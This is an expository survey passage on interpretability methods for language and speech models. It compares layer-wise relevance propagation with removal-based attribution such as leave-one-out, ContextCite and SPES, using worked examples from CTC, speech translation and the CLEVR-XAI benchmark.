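Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, showed how much an explanation can depend on the rival word. GPT-2 continued "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". Explanations of that word's score alone usually put the most weight on the word just before it, here "from", which rules out verbs without "-ing". When the explanation compared "barking" with "crying", it pointed to "dog", and when it compared "barking" with "walking", it pointed to "stop".

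Yin and Neubig then used 12 kinds of sentence pairs that differ in one grammatical point and checked whether the explanations picked out the word that determines the correct form. Overall, the contrastive explanations did this better than the ordinary ones, which did not always beat random scores. The gain tended to grow with the distance between the deciding word and the predicted one, which is encouraging for question answering, where the deciding phrase may be hundreds of words away. However, Yin and Neubig used gradients and word removal, so their results support the choice of target but do not test LRP.

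Someone still has to choose the rival answer, and what the heatmap explains depends on that choice. If the rival is "1932", the heatmap shows why the model chose a duration. If the rival is "eight years of work", the start logits are the same and cancel, so the heatmap explains only where the answer ends. A program that always used the model's second choice as the rival could easily pick an overlapping span like this one.

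### Which score explains a transcript

With CTC, the score of a transcript is spread over many frames and many layouts. Two frames and one letter are enough to show the difficulty. Suppose that the first frame gives the letter "a" a probability of 0.6 and the blank 0.4, and that the second gives each of them 0.5. Three layouts produce the transcript "a":

| First frame | Second frame | Probability |
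|---|---|---|
| a | a | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 |
| a | blank | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 |
| blank | a | 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 |

The transcript "a" therefore scores 0.8. The remaining 0.2 belongs to two blanks, which give an empty transcript.

Explaining the symbol scores of only the most probable layout would account for just 0.3 of the 0.8. Two layouts also tie for most probable here, and they differ in whether the second frame emits a letter.

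It is also possible to use all the layouts and ask how much each frame took part in producing the letter. For frame *t*, the weight is

$$w_t = \frac{\text{probability of the layouts that give “a” and emit it at frame } t}{\text{probability of all layouts that give “a”}}$$

The first frame emits "a" in layouts with a combined probability of 0.3 + 0.3, so its weight is 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. The second frame emits it in layouts with a combined probability of 0.3 + 0.2, so its weight is 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. The weights add up to more than 1 because both frames emit the letter in one of the layouts. Training a CTC model already involves computing these weights, so they require little extra computation.

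The weights could scale the logits that start LRP's backward pass, though this is an illustration and not an established method. Suppose the logits for "a" are 2 in the first frame and 1.6 in the second. Multiplying each by its weight gives starting relevances of 0.75 × 2 = 1.5 and 0.625 × 1.6 = 1. The usual rules would then carry both amounts back to the audio, where they would overlap if the network had used the same sounds for both frames.

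This procedure has two weaknesses. The relevances would add up to 2.5, which is neither the transcript's probability nor its logarithm. It also treats the weights as fixed, as the signal-take-all rule treats a gate, although the weights depend on the audio too. A sound would therefore receive no relevance for making one layout more plausible than another.

When a recording is long, people may not want to explain a score for the whole transcript. Someone investigating an error usually wants to know why the recognizer wrote one particular word. Conti, Fucci and colleagues (2025) developed scores for this kind of question in *The Unheard Alternative*. They studied models that translate English speech directly into written French, Spanish or Italian. To translate "I am curious" into Italian, a model must choose between the masculine "curioso" and the feminine "curiosa". The English words do not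 specify a gender, but the speaker's voice might influence the choice.

These models build words from smaller tokens, so Conti and colleagues first had to work out the probability of a whole word. They multiplied the probabilities of its tokens and included the probability that the word ends after the last one, because the same tokens can also begin a longer word. The Italian "professore", for example, is also the beginning of the feminine "professoressa".

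They then masked random groups of regions in the spectrogram, a map of the energy at each frequency over time, and measured how the probabilities changed. A common way to compare two words is to take the drop in the chosen word's probability and subtract the drop in the rival's. The team's preferred score is instead the drop in the chosen word's share of the two probabilities, p(chosen) / (p(chosen) + p(rival)). Invented numbers show how the two can disagree:

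| Audio | Chosen word | Rival | Difference score | Share score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.90 | 0.010 | | |
| Region A masked | 0.45 | 0.005 | 0.445 | 0 |
| Region B masked | 0.85 | 0.050 | 0.090 | 0.045 |

Masking region A halves both probabilities, so the region affects whether the model outputs "curious" but not the word's gender. The difference score still ranks it first. On the English–French data, maps based on the difference score had a correlation of 0.93 with maps that ignored the rival, compared with 0.33 for maps based on the share score.

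Deletion tests supported the same conclusion. After Conti and colleagues removed the top 2% of the input ranked by the difference score, the model produced either form of the word less than 20% of the time. With the share score, it still produced one of them more than 30% of the time after 20% of the input was removed. In the cases where it still produced one of the two forms, removing the top 5% switched over 70% of feminine forms to masculine, but at most about 30% of masculine forms to feminine. Conti and colleagues suggest that masculine may be the model's default. If so, no part of the audio caused the model to choose it, so no heatmap over the audio could explain the choice.

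A difference of logits does not fail the way the difference score does. For two single tokens, the logit difference is the logarithm of the ratio between their probabilities. Masking region A leaves that ratio at 90, while masking region B lowers it to 17. As a target for LRP, the logit difference therefore behaves like the share score, although Conti and colleagues did not test LRP.

### The audio and the text so far

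In an encoder-decoder recognizer such as Whisper, each token's score depends on both the recording and the text generated so far. After "thank you very", the score for "much" may depend more on the text than on the sound. An explanation that covers only the audio would leave out the text's contribution.

Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2020), in *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation*, used LRP to divide a score in this way for English-to-French translation. They started from the logit of the model's top-ranked token and propagated its relevance down through the decoder. Every decoder layer uses the encoder's output, so some relevance went to the encoder at each layer. They propagated that part down to the English source words, and the rest went to the French words already produced. For example, if the source words receive 6 of a logit of 8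 and the French words receive 2, their shares are 0.75 and 0.25.

To keep the shares between 0 and 1, Voita and colleagues used a rule that divides relevance only among positive contributions. If two inputs contribute 3 and −1 and the relevance is 2, the first input gets 2 and the second gets nothing. The explanation therefore doesn't show which source words counted against the chosen token. They had also tried giving negative contributions equal weight, but rejected this because the patterns in the heatmaps looked unreasonable to them, though how a heatmap looks may differ from how faithful it is to the model.

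They averaged the shares over 1,000 sentence pairs of equal length and found that the source's share fell as the translation got longer, with a sharp drop at the end-of-sentence token. When they replaced the partial translation with unrelated French text, the source's share dropped at every position, even if the unrelated text was only one token long. The models tended to continue the unrelated text and rely less on the source sentence.

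Training also affected the balance. Models trained on more sentence pairs, from 1 million up to 30 million, generally relied more on the source and concentrated on fewer of its words. The team also tried minimum risk training, which scores a model on its own translations instead of always supplying the correct preceding words, as standard training does. Of the models they compared, this one kept the highest source share when given unrelated text. Earlier research had found that minimum risk training reduces hallucinations, which are fluent translations that do not match the source. This agreement is some evidence that the shares measure something real.

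Exact values, such as a given token being 75% due to the source, are less reliable than comparisons between models or positions. Arras and colleagues left this version of LRP out of their 2025 comparison because it does not conserve relevance within attention layers and can be numerically unstable. If one route loses more relevance than the other, the shares can be wrong even when they add up to 1.

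The same division of relevance would suit speech recognition, with the recording as the source and the transcript so far as the earlier text. One could give a recognizer the wrong opening words and see whether the recording's share of relevance falls, or check whether that share is low where the recognizer outputs words that nobody spoke.

The closest experiment on audio is in *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time*, which used AttnLRP on language models that accept sound. For 100 clips, the researchers asked Qwen2-Audio whether a sound that was present could be heard. The audio received 34% of the relevance and the text 66%. Of the audio's relevance, 31% fell within the time when the sound occurred. Low audio shares tended to go with wrong answers. But the text was mainly a question, which the model needs in order to know what to listen for,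 so a large text share is not in itself a fault. The relevance was also traced back only to the tokens that the audio encoder produces, not to the recording.

### The parts of a recording

Voita and colleagues could end their backward pass at words. For a recording, several kinds of input unit are possible, and their numbers differ enormously. Three seconds of speech might contain:

| Input unit | Approximate number |
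|---|---|
| Waveform samples, at 16,000 per second | 48,000 |
| Spectrogram cells, with 80 frequency bands and 100 steps per second | 24,000 |
| Frames, at 100 per second | 300 |
| Phonemes, the distinct sounds of a language | 30 |
| Words | 8 |

Comanducci, Antonacci and Sarti (2024), in *Interpreting End-to-End Deep Learning Models for Speech Source Localization*, applied LRP at the finest level, that of individual audio samples. Their two networks took raw audio from 16 microphones and estimated where in a room a person was speaking. Zeroing the most relevant samples first raised the error faster than zeroing samples at random or starting with the loudest, so the relevances reflected something the networks used. The advantage over starting with the loudest lasted until about 60% of the samples had been zeroed.

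But the team could conclude almost nothing from the relevances of individual samples, so they had to treat the relevances as a sound signal and turn it into a spectrogram. The spectrogram showed that relevance followed the timing of the speech, including its pauses, but did not preserve the phonemes. That makes sense for locating a speaker, since the networks can compare when the sound reaches each microphone.

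Comanducci and colleagues also used the relevance signals instead of the microphone signals to estimate those time differences with a standard formula. For microphones 75 centimetres apart in the room with the most noise and echo, the share of badly wrong estimates fell from 34.6% to 18.0% for one network and 23.9% for the other. In the room with the least noise and echo, it rose from 3.3% to 21.1% and 14.9%, respectively. They concluded that the networks had learned to remove noise and echo, but these mixed results make that conclusion less certain.

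Because relevances add up, one can compute them for samples or spectrogram cells and then sum them over larger units. This keeps the total, but positive and negative relevances within a unit can cancel. A word whose samples have relevances of 5 and −5 gets zero, the same as a word the network ignored. Summing also requires the boundaries of the larger units, which can come from forced alignment, a method that matches a known transcript to the times when its words or phonemes are spoken.

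Pastor, Koudounas and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Speech Classification Models via Word-Level Audio Segments and Paralinguistic Features*, used words as the units. Their method is leave-one-out: they silenced the stretch of audio for each word and measured how far the probability of a class fell. One classifier turned spoken commands into an action, an object and a location. For "Turn up the bedroom heat", the results were:

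| Class | Turn | up | the | bedroom | heat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action: increase | 0.250 | 0.545 | 0.260 | 0.139 | 0.021 |
| Object: heat | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.014 | 0.550 |
| Location: bedroom | 0.002 | 0.006 | 0.087 | 0.997 | 0.323 |

This table is easy to read, whereas relevance scores for 48,000 individual samples would not be. The most relevant word in each row is the expected one, although "the" was slightly more relevant to the action than "turn". Across the test set, masking the words ranked as relevant to the action lowered its probability by 0.619 on average, compared with 0.294 for random rankings.

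A speech model responds to more than words. Pastor and colleagues also altered whole recordings, and found that adding background noise lowered the probability of the predicted action by 0.59 on average, while changing the pitch had little effect. Noise and pitch can extend over the entire recording, so dividing it into segments of any length cannot isolate the relevance of either one.

*Phoneme Discretized Saliency Maps for Explainable Detection of AI-Generated Voice* (Gupta, Ravanelli and colleagues, 2024) uses phonemes to explain classifiers that distinguish real from synthetic speech. The method computes an ordinary heatmap over the spectrogram and uses a separate speech recognizer to find the phoneme boundaries. It then pools the heatmap's values within each phoneme, keeps the highest-scoring phonemes, and marks every frequency during those phonemes as relevant.

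To test the maps, they removed the marked parts and measured the drop in the classifier's probability. For one heatmap method, integrated gradients, the average drops were:

| Synthetic voice | Original heatmap | Selected phonemes | Random phonemes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tacotron2 | 0.00001 | 0.10 | 0.037 |
| FastSpeech2 | 0.001 | 0.35 | 0.27 |

The gain over the original heatmaps is very large, but much of it comes from removing whole phonemes. For FastSpeech2, removing random phonemes achieved most of the effect. The original heatmaps may also have been better than their scores suggest. In a simpler test, Gupta and colleagues added a burst of noise and trained a classifier to detect it. The heatmap highlighted the right place, but removing only the highlighted cells left enough noise for the classifier to detect.

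The results also depended on how the team pooled the values. Averaging worked better for Tacotron2 and summing for FastSpeech2, and ignoring the signs helped only for FastSpeech2. The team did not include LRP among the heatmap methods it compared, but anyone who groups LRP relevances into phonemes would face the same choices.

The right input unit depends on the task. Word-level relevance is useful for a command classifier, where it can show that "up" led to "increase", but it is hardly informative for a speech recognizer, where it would show only that the sound of "heat" led to the word "heat". Explaining why the recognizer wrote "heat" and not "eat" would require units at least as fine as phonemes.

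### The meaning of zero

Even after the input units are chosen, LRP's result can depend on how the input is scaled. Under the basic rule, an input's share of the relevance is proportional to its value times a weight, so an input with a value of zero gets no relevance. In audio, which sounds have the value zero is often a matter of convention.

Suppose a network computes the score 2*x* − 4 and *x* is 5. The input contributes 10 and the bias −4, so the score is 6 and LRP gives *x* a relevance of 10. Now suppose the average value of *x* is 2, and someone subtracts this average from *x* before the network receives the input. The new input is *x′* = 3, and the same function becomes 2*x′*. The score is still 6, but the input's relevance falls from 10 to 6.

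Both figures are correct. The score would be −4 if *x* were 0, and 0 if *x* were at its average, so the input contributes 10 compared with the first reference point and 6 compared with the second.

Speech models often receive the logarithm of the energy in each frequency band, and preprocessing may subtract an average from it. Without the subtraction, zero means an energy of 1 in the software's units, so changing the units changes which energy zero represents. With the subtraction, zero means average energy. A sound of average loudness would then get no relevance, while silence, with its strongly negative values, could get a lot.

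The CTC example has a related problem if the score being explained is the logit of "a" minus the logit of the blank. The two are equally likely in the second frame, so the difference is zero and that frame has no relevance to propagate. Yet if the probability of "a" in the second frame had been zero, the transcript's probability would have dropped from 0.8 to 0.6.

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) turned this dependence into a general criticism in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*. They trained a network on images of handwritten digits with pixel values between 0 and 1. They then shifted the pixel values to between −1 and 0 and made a second network that differed only in its first-layer biases, which cancelled the shift. The two networks gave identical outputs and gradients for every image, but LRP produced different heatmaps.

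Kindermans and colleagues also added a checkerboard pattern to every image and adjusted the biases to cancel it. The checkerboard then appeared in the heatmaps of several methods, including LRP, although it had no effect on the predictions. A person can spot a checkerboard in a picture of a digit, but they warn that such failures are harder to notice in audio and language, where people cannot easily check a heatmap by eye.

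This criticism is limited because a finished model normally prepares its input in one fixed way, so its heatmaps all use the same reference point. The risk is that readers will compare heatmaps from models that prepare audio differently, or assume that a sound with zero relevance did not affect the output.

The problem is also confined to the last step of the backward pass. The two digit networks had the same values in every layer above the input, so LRP assigned the same relevances there. A different rule for the first layer can therefore remove the discrepancy. Comanducci and colleagues used such a rule, the *w² rule*, because raw audio samples can be positive or negative and have no fixed limits. It divides relevance in proportion to the squared weights:

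$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{w_{ij}^2}{\sum_k w_{kj}^2} \cdot R_j$$

Here $w_{ij}$ is the weight from input *i* to neuron *j*. With weights of 2 and 1, a relevance of 5 splits into 4 and 1 whatever the input values are. In the example above, *x* is the only input, so it gets a relevance of 6 both before and after the subtraction.

The w² rule ignores the input values in the final step, so a silent sample can receive as much relevance as a loud one. The study of speaker location used this rule throughout and did not compare it with other first-layer rules. Its deletion test therefore supports the combination of rules as a whole, but does not show whether the w² rule made the explanations more faithful.

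## The view that removing input is a better guide than propagating relevance

The methods behind both views so far explain a score by passing it back through the network. A third view is that it is better to ignore the inside of the network, remove part of the input, run the model again and see how the output changes. If a review's score for "very negative" falls from 5 to 2 without the word "horrible", that word contributed 3 points.

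The simplest version is leave-one-out, which Pastor and colleagues used when they silenced single words in spoken commands. The value for unit *i* is

$$\mathrm{LOO}_i = f(x) - f(x_{\setminus i})$$

where $f(x)$ is the target score for the full input and $f(x_{\setminus i})$ is the score without unit *i*. In a network that only computes weighted sums, this agrees with LRP. If two inputs contribute 3 and −1 to a score of 2, removing the first changes the score by 3 and removing the second changes it by −1. The two methods can disagree once a network multiplies signals or applies nonlinear functions.

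### The case for removal

Anyone can check a leave-one-out value by running the model twice, but people can only test LRP's relevance scores indirectly because the scores don't predict any particular observation.

Removal also needs no rules for gates or attention, and it works with any output that someone can score. For a transcript, the score can be the log-probability of the text or the number of words that change when the recognizer runs again without part of the audio. LRP could not start from the word count, because no neuron computes it.

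The most formal argument concerns *implementation invariance*, the requirement that two networks with the same output for every input get the same explanation. Leave-one-out satisfies it automatically because it uses only outputs. You, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, prove that AttnLRP does not. Their example is a network that multiplies three inputs, 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. It can multiply the first two inputs first or the last two first, and AttnLRP gives each factor of a product half of the relevance:

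| Input | LRP for (2 × 3) × 4 | LRP for 2 × (3 × 4) | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 12 | 24 |
| 3 | 6 | 6 | 24 |
| 4 | 12 | 6 | 24 |

In the first grouping, (2 × 3) × 4, the last step multiplies 6 by 4, so each gets half of the total relevance of 24, or 12. The 6 came from 2 × 3, so its 12 is split again, leaving 2 and 3 with 6 each. The second grouping, 2 × (3 × 4), computes the same function but assigns 12 to the 2 and 6 each to the 3 and the 4.

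Leave-one-out gives every input 24 because setting any of them to zero reduces the output from 24 to zero. These values add up to 72, three times the output. Leave-one-out measures how much the output drops without each input, while LRP divides the output among the inputs.

You et al. also trained small attention networks on images of handwritten digits. Without a softmax, such a network can multiply its queries, keys and values in either order. With the same weights, both orders gave the same outputs, but their AttnLRP relevances had a correlation of only 0.79 with each other. Their correlations with the leave-one-out values were 0.07 and −0.07. Integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one, gave the same explanation for both orders. Its correlation with leave-one-out was −0.37, however, so implementation invariance alone doesn't make a method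 agree with leave-one-out.

In an ordinary transformer, the softmax between the two multiplications prevents this regrouping. The experiment shows a flaw in the rule but does not show how much that flaw distorts explanations of real models.

### A dispute about sentiment analysis

You and colleagues next compared the methods on versions of BERT-base, a 12-layer transformer, fine-tuned on film reviews from SST (short sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank) or IMDB (much longer reviews). They masked one token at a time, recorded the change in the predicted class's logit, and measured how well each method's relevances correlated with these changes. They also ran a deletion test, scored by the gap between deleting the least relevant tokens first and deleting the most relevant first (a larger gap is better).

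| Method | SST: correlation | SST: deletion gap | IMDB: correlation | IMDB: deletion gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1 | 0.78 | 1 | 3.14 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.72 |

CP-LRP, which holds the attention weights fixed, agreed with leave-one-out much better than AttnLRP did on SST, but hardly better on IMDB. AttnLRP did better than CP-LRP on the deletion test on SST, as it had when Achtibat and colleagues tested Llama 2 on film reviews.

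The choice between these rules is disputed even for sentiment analysis, where there is a single class score and the input units are short pieces of text. The difficulty of answering questions or transcribing speech therefore can't explain the disagreement.

To find which layers make the two methods differ, You and colleagues switched individual layers from AttnLRP's treatment of attention to CP-LRP's. On SST, switching layer 10 alone raised the correlation from 0.22 to 0.32, the largest gain from any single layer, while switching layer 1 or layer 12 made no difference. Switching the last six layers raised it to 0.55, slightly more than switching all twelve, but switching the first six raised it only to 0.29.

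They conclude that AttnLRP's softmax rule causes the most error in the middle and late layers. The IMDB correlations fit this less well, because switching the last three layers lowered the correlation from 0.25 to 0.21, and switching the first seven, eight or nine gave the best result, 0.30.

The softmax rule could go wrong because it relies on a tangent line, which is accurate only for small changes. Suppose a token attends to two others and both logits are 5, so each gets a weight of 0.5. If the first logit fell to zero, its weight would fall to about 0.007, but the tangent line predicts a fall of 1.25, to an impossible weight of −0.75. However, CP-LRP also skips AttnLRP's equal split between attention weights and values, which may explain some of the difference between the methods.

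The deletion gaps also raise doubt about using leave-one-out as the reference. On IMDB, its ranking scored less than half as well as either version of LRP, possibly because of repetition. If a long review calls a film "dull" in three places, removing any one changes the score little, so all three get low values, even though removing all three could change it a lot.

### When removal confuses the model

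Another objection to removal is that the altered input may be unlike anything in the model's training data. *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations* (Arras, Osman and colleagues, 2019) showed how severe this problem can be, using a task whose correct explanation was known in advance.

Each step of an input sequence had two slots, one holding a number and the other a zero. In exactly two steps, the number was in the first slot. Some LSTMs learned to add these two numbers, and others learned to subtract the later one from the earlier one. The team trained 50 networks for each task, with just one hidden unit each, and the networks solved the tasks almost perfectly. Only these two numbers affect the correct answer, so they should get all the relevance. Their actual share, ignoring signs, was:

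| Method | Addition | Subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out, by zeroing one step | 99.82% | 25.4% |
| LRP with all relevance to the signal | 99.95% | 99.3% |
| LRP with an equal split | 54.09% | 42.3% |

A network can add numbers in any order, but it must keep track of which came first to subtract them, and an LSTM uses its gates for that. Arras and colleagues think leave-one-out probably failed because the networks had always received two relevant numbers in training and gave unreliable outputs when one was missing. The training data also had no empty steps, which may be why zeroing the irrelevant steps changed the output so much.

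A defender of removal could reply that the output did change, so leave-one-out correctly described how these networks respond to an empty step. But people usually want an explanation of how the network handled the original sequence, which had no empty steps.

On real text, removal and LRP were much closer. Arras and colleagues deleted up to three words per sentence from the film reviews used in the 2017 experiment, with the same LSTM. They rescaled the change in accuracy so that random deletion scored 0% and a leave-one-out ranking based on the class probability scored 100%. The other rankings scored:

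| Ranking | Supporting words deleted first | Opposing words deleted first |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out on the raw class score | 96% | 50% |
| LRP with all relevance to the signal | 97% | 49% |
| LRP with an equal split | −3% | 3% |

As in 2017, the first column covers correctly classified sentences and the second covers misclassified ones. The test favours rankings made by removing words, because it removes words too. LRP still matched leave-one-out when both explained the raw score, so its weaker result in the second column seems to come from the choice of target score, since the probability also depends on the scores of the other classes.

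The arithmetic task can't show that LRP explains larger models correctly, because its networks are tiny and compute a simple sum or difference. Arras and colleagues call passing the test necessary but not sufficient. The task also can't show how often removing input disrupts a large language model, which was trained on far more varied text than these sequences and may handle a missing word better.

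The equal split did badly in both experiments, and AttnLRP uses the same split for attention. These results fit the finding that CP-LRP is closer to leave-one-out on SST. But an LSTM gate and an attention weight play different roles, so the LSTM results don't show which rule suits transformers.

### Removing sentences from a context

For a generated answer, *AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) defines the leave-one-out value of part of the context as the drop in the answer's log-probability when that part is removed. Contexts in TyDi QA, a dataset of questions about Wikipedia articles, average about 166 sentences, so computing this value for every sentence takes about 167 runs of the model per answer, including one with the full context.

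Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, reduce this number by removing many sentences at once. Their method has five steps:

1. The model answers the question with the full context. This answer stays fixed from then on.
2. ContextCite creates random versions of the context, often just 32, each of which keeps every sentence with a probability of one half.
3. For each version, the model computes the probability *p* of the original answer. ContextCite converts it to log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which has no upper or lower limit and so suits a linear model better.
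4. ContextCite fits a linear model that predicts this number from the sentences present. It uses LASSO, a form of regression that sets many weights to exactly zero.
5. The weight of each sentence becomes its score.

Suppose that one sentence about the bridge says how long the work took and another says which bridge it was. If their weights are 4 and 2 and the constant is −3, the model predicts these probabilities for the answer "eight years":

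| Sentences present | Predicted value | Probability of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 3 | 0.95 |
| Only the first | 1 | 0.73 |
| Only the second | −1 | 0.27 |
| Neither | −3 | 0.05 |

So few runs can be enough because an answer usually depends on only a few sentences. In one example about the weather in Antarctica, two sentences out of 98 accounted for most of the effect, and 32 runs were enough to find them. In theory, the number of runs needed grows in proportion to the number of sentences that matter, but only with the logarithm of the total number of sentences.

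Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the method with two language models on two question-answering datasets and one news summarization dataset. With 32 runs, it matched or beat leave-one-out, attention weights and gradients at finding the sentences that affected the answer. They did not compare it with LRP. The linear model predicted the effects of removal less accurately when the input was divided into words instead of sentences. Word-level scores may need more runs, because more of the words may matter and words depend on one another more than sentences do. LRP, by contrast, assigns a relevance score to every token in a single backward pass.

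Removing a sentence can also change the meaning of what remains. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." Without the second sentence, "he" refers to John. The model's own earlier text can also make a source's effect harder to detect. If an answer says that someone was born in 1990 and is therefore 34, removing the source of the birth year may have little effect on the age, because the age follows from the year already in the answer.

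A sentence that supports the answer may also score near zero because the model already learned the fact in training. In *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) fine-tuned three language models on the documents that supplied half of the passages in the test contexts. They compared how four attribution methods, including ContextCite, ranked the passages before and after fine-tuning. Agreement between the rankings was between 0.34 and 0.56, where 1 means identical rankings.

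Trinh and colleagues count this as a failure because the passages still support the answer. But if the model would give the same answer without a passage, a low score correctly describes the effect of removing it. The score would be just as low, however, if the model took the answer from the passage but could also have produced it without the passage. A method that follows the computation, such as LRP, could in principle tell these cases apart, but this study did not include LRP.

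### Masking a recording and its transcript

Fucci, Gaido and colleagues (2024), in *SPES*, apply removal to encoder-decoder models that transcribe or translate speech. SPES produces two heatmaps for each output token, one over the recording and one over the text so far:

1. A clustering algorithm from image processing divides the spectrogram into small patches of neighbouring cells with similar energy. SPES does this at three scales, with 400, 500 and 600 patches per second for recordings of up to 7.5 seconds in speech recognition. For longer recordings, the number of patches stops growing.
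2. SPES masks about half of the patches at random and runs the model with the earlier tokens unchanged. It repeats this 20,000 times.
3. After each run, it measures how far the probabilities of all possible next tokens have moved, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if nothing has changed. For example, if "heat" and "eat" go from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.5 each, the divergence is about 0.37.
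4. The score of each spectrogram cell is the average divergence over the runs that masked it.
5. SPES then leaves the recording intact and masks about 40% of the earlier tokens at random, 2,000 times, to score those tokens in the same way.

SPES masks a patch by setting it to zero, which is the average energy because the model normalizes each recording. The training procedure also set parts of the spectrogram to zero to make the model more robust, so Fucci and colleagues argue that the masked recordings resemble what the model was trained on. This answers part of the objection from the arithmetic task. However, the standard training procedure blanks whole strips of time or frequency, while SPES removes about half of the recording in scattered patches.

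The divergence covers the whole vocabulary, so it registers when masking makes a rival token more likely. SPES scored 92.5 out of 100 in a deletion test on speech recognition, compared with 87.4 when it used only the change in the chosen token's probability. But the divergence is never negative, so the heatmaps can't show that a sound made a token less likely.

Some of the results make phonetic sense. For "so", the high-scoring frequencies included some above 4,000 Hz, where the hiss of the "s" is strong. For "no", the scores peaked near 300 Hz, which matches the low murmur of the "n". For question marks and other punctuation, the scores were scattered over the spectrogram, and the earlier text sometimes explained more of the prediction. For a closing bracket, the highest-scoring earlier token was often the opening bracket.

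The LRP method of Voita and colleagues shows what share of each translated token came from the source text and what share from the target text. The two SPES heatmaps don't show the equivalent share for audio, because SPES standardizes each map separately before putting both on a common scale, which discards the difference in their overall size. Fucci and colleagues compared SPES only with other masking methods, so their results don't show whether it is more faithful than LRP on speech.

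### The cost in model runs

All of these methods cost more than LRP, by very different amounts:

| Method | Example | Model runs |
|---|---|---|
| LRP | One target score | 1 forward and 1 backward |
| ContextCite | Answer from 98 sentences | 32 forward |
| Leave-one-out | Answer from 98 sentences | 99 forward |
| SPES | Tokens of one transcript | 22,000 forward |

The comparison is a little unfair to removal because LRP needs a new backward pass for every target score. Explaining a 30-token transcript token by token would take 30 backward passes. ContextCite can reuse its 32 runs for every statement in an answer. SPES can also reuse its runs for every token in a transcript, because a decoder with a fixed transcript computes the probabilities at every position in one run. The masked runs are also independent, so a user with enough hardware can do them at the same time. Thirty-two runs may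 be acceptable for a question about a passage, but explaining a large speech test set at 22,000 runs per recording takes a lot of compute.

Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, try to reduce the computation needed for leave-one-out itself. Their method treats removing part of the prompt as gradually reducing the attention to it, and uses derivatives at the full prompt to predict the effect of complete removal. A backward pass supplies the first derivatives, and random probes estimate the higher ones. The method then computes exact results for the cases with the largest expected errors. They prove that, if the higher-order terms shrink fast enough, the number of runs needed for a given accuracy does not depend on the length of the prompt, although each run takes more computation than an ordinary one.

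Liaw and colleagues tried the method on Llama-3.2-1B with 12 short passages, one of which contained the answer. The terms did shrink over the four orders they measured. They acknowledge that removing each passage in turn may be faster with so few passages, and they have not yet demonstrated the saving on a long prompt.

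## Does relevance show why a question-answering model gave its answer?

A sentiment classifier performs the same task on every review, so each review has one set of relevant words. In question answering, the relevant part of the input depends on the question, so a good explanation should change when the question changes, even if the rest of the input stays the same.

*Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (Arras, Osman and Samek, 2020) used this property to test LRP on visual question answering, in which a model answers questions about an image. Later experiments used questions about written passages, and then questions whose answers are not in any passage.

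### Finding the right object in an image

The benchmark builds on CLEVR, a dataset of scenes with simple shapes on a grey surface. The benchmark has 10,000 images, each containing 3 to 10 objects that vary in colour, material, size and shape. A program generated both the scenes and the questions, so the team knew which objects each question was about and which pixels they covered. For "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?", the relevant pixels are those of the only tiny cyan sphere. The team made 39,761 simple questions of this kind and 100,000 complex ones, which can involve counting, comparisons or spatial relations.

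The model is a Relation Network. A convolutional network processes the image, an LSTM processes the question, and further layers combine every pair of image locations with the question. The model then chooses one of 28 answers, so its target score is a class score, as in sentiment analysis. It answered 98.2% of the simple questions correctly.

Arras and colleagues scored each heatmap in two ways. Mass accuracy is the share of the total relevance that lies on the target object. Rank accuracy looks only at the order of the pixels: if the object covers 200 pixels, it is the share of the 200 most relevant pixels that lie on the object. For simple questions that the network answered correctly, the averages were:

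| Method | Mass on target object | Rank on target object | Mass on any object |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.97 |
| Gradient | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.66 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.32 |

Integrated gradients kept relevance off the background as well as LRP did, but assigned more of it to the wrong objects. LRP also did well on complex questions that didn't involve counting, with a mass accuracy of 0.82 for the objects that the question singles out, compared with 0.67 for integrated gradients. On simple questions that the network answered with very high confidence, LRP's mass accuracy rose from 0.85 to 0.90, so some of the misplaced relevance may reflect the network's uncertainty.

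This is good evidence that relevance can pick out the part of an image that a question asks about. The network's output was a word such as "metal", which has no location, but LRP still traced the word's score back to the right place in the image.

However, the result depended heavily on the choice of rules. The team tuned every method on the benchmark and reported the best version of each. For LRP, the best version divided relevance only among positive contributions and used a special rule for the pixels. Using the epsilon rule throughout the network "performed very poorly", although that rule had worked well for text. Someone who reused the setup from sentiment analysis would have concluded that LRP fails at visual question answering.

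The mass scores also make the heatmaps look more concentrated than they were. A colour image has three numbers per pixel, and the team tried ten ways to combine their relevances. The methods with the highest mass accuracy squared the values. If a pixel on the object has a relevance of 3 and one elsewhere has 1, the object's share is 75% before squaring and 90% after. Squaring also removes the signs, so the benchmark does not test whether LRP got the signs right.

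Finally, the team computed relevance only for the image, so the heatmaps show which object contributed to the answer "metal" but not which words in the question singled out that object.

### Overlap with the answer in a passage

Two teams tested LRP on the text dataset SQuAD 2.0, leaving out the questions that have no answer in the passage. Both measured *span overlap*, which is how far the most relevant tokens coincide with the answer's words in the passage.

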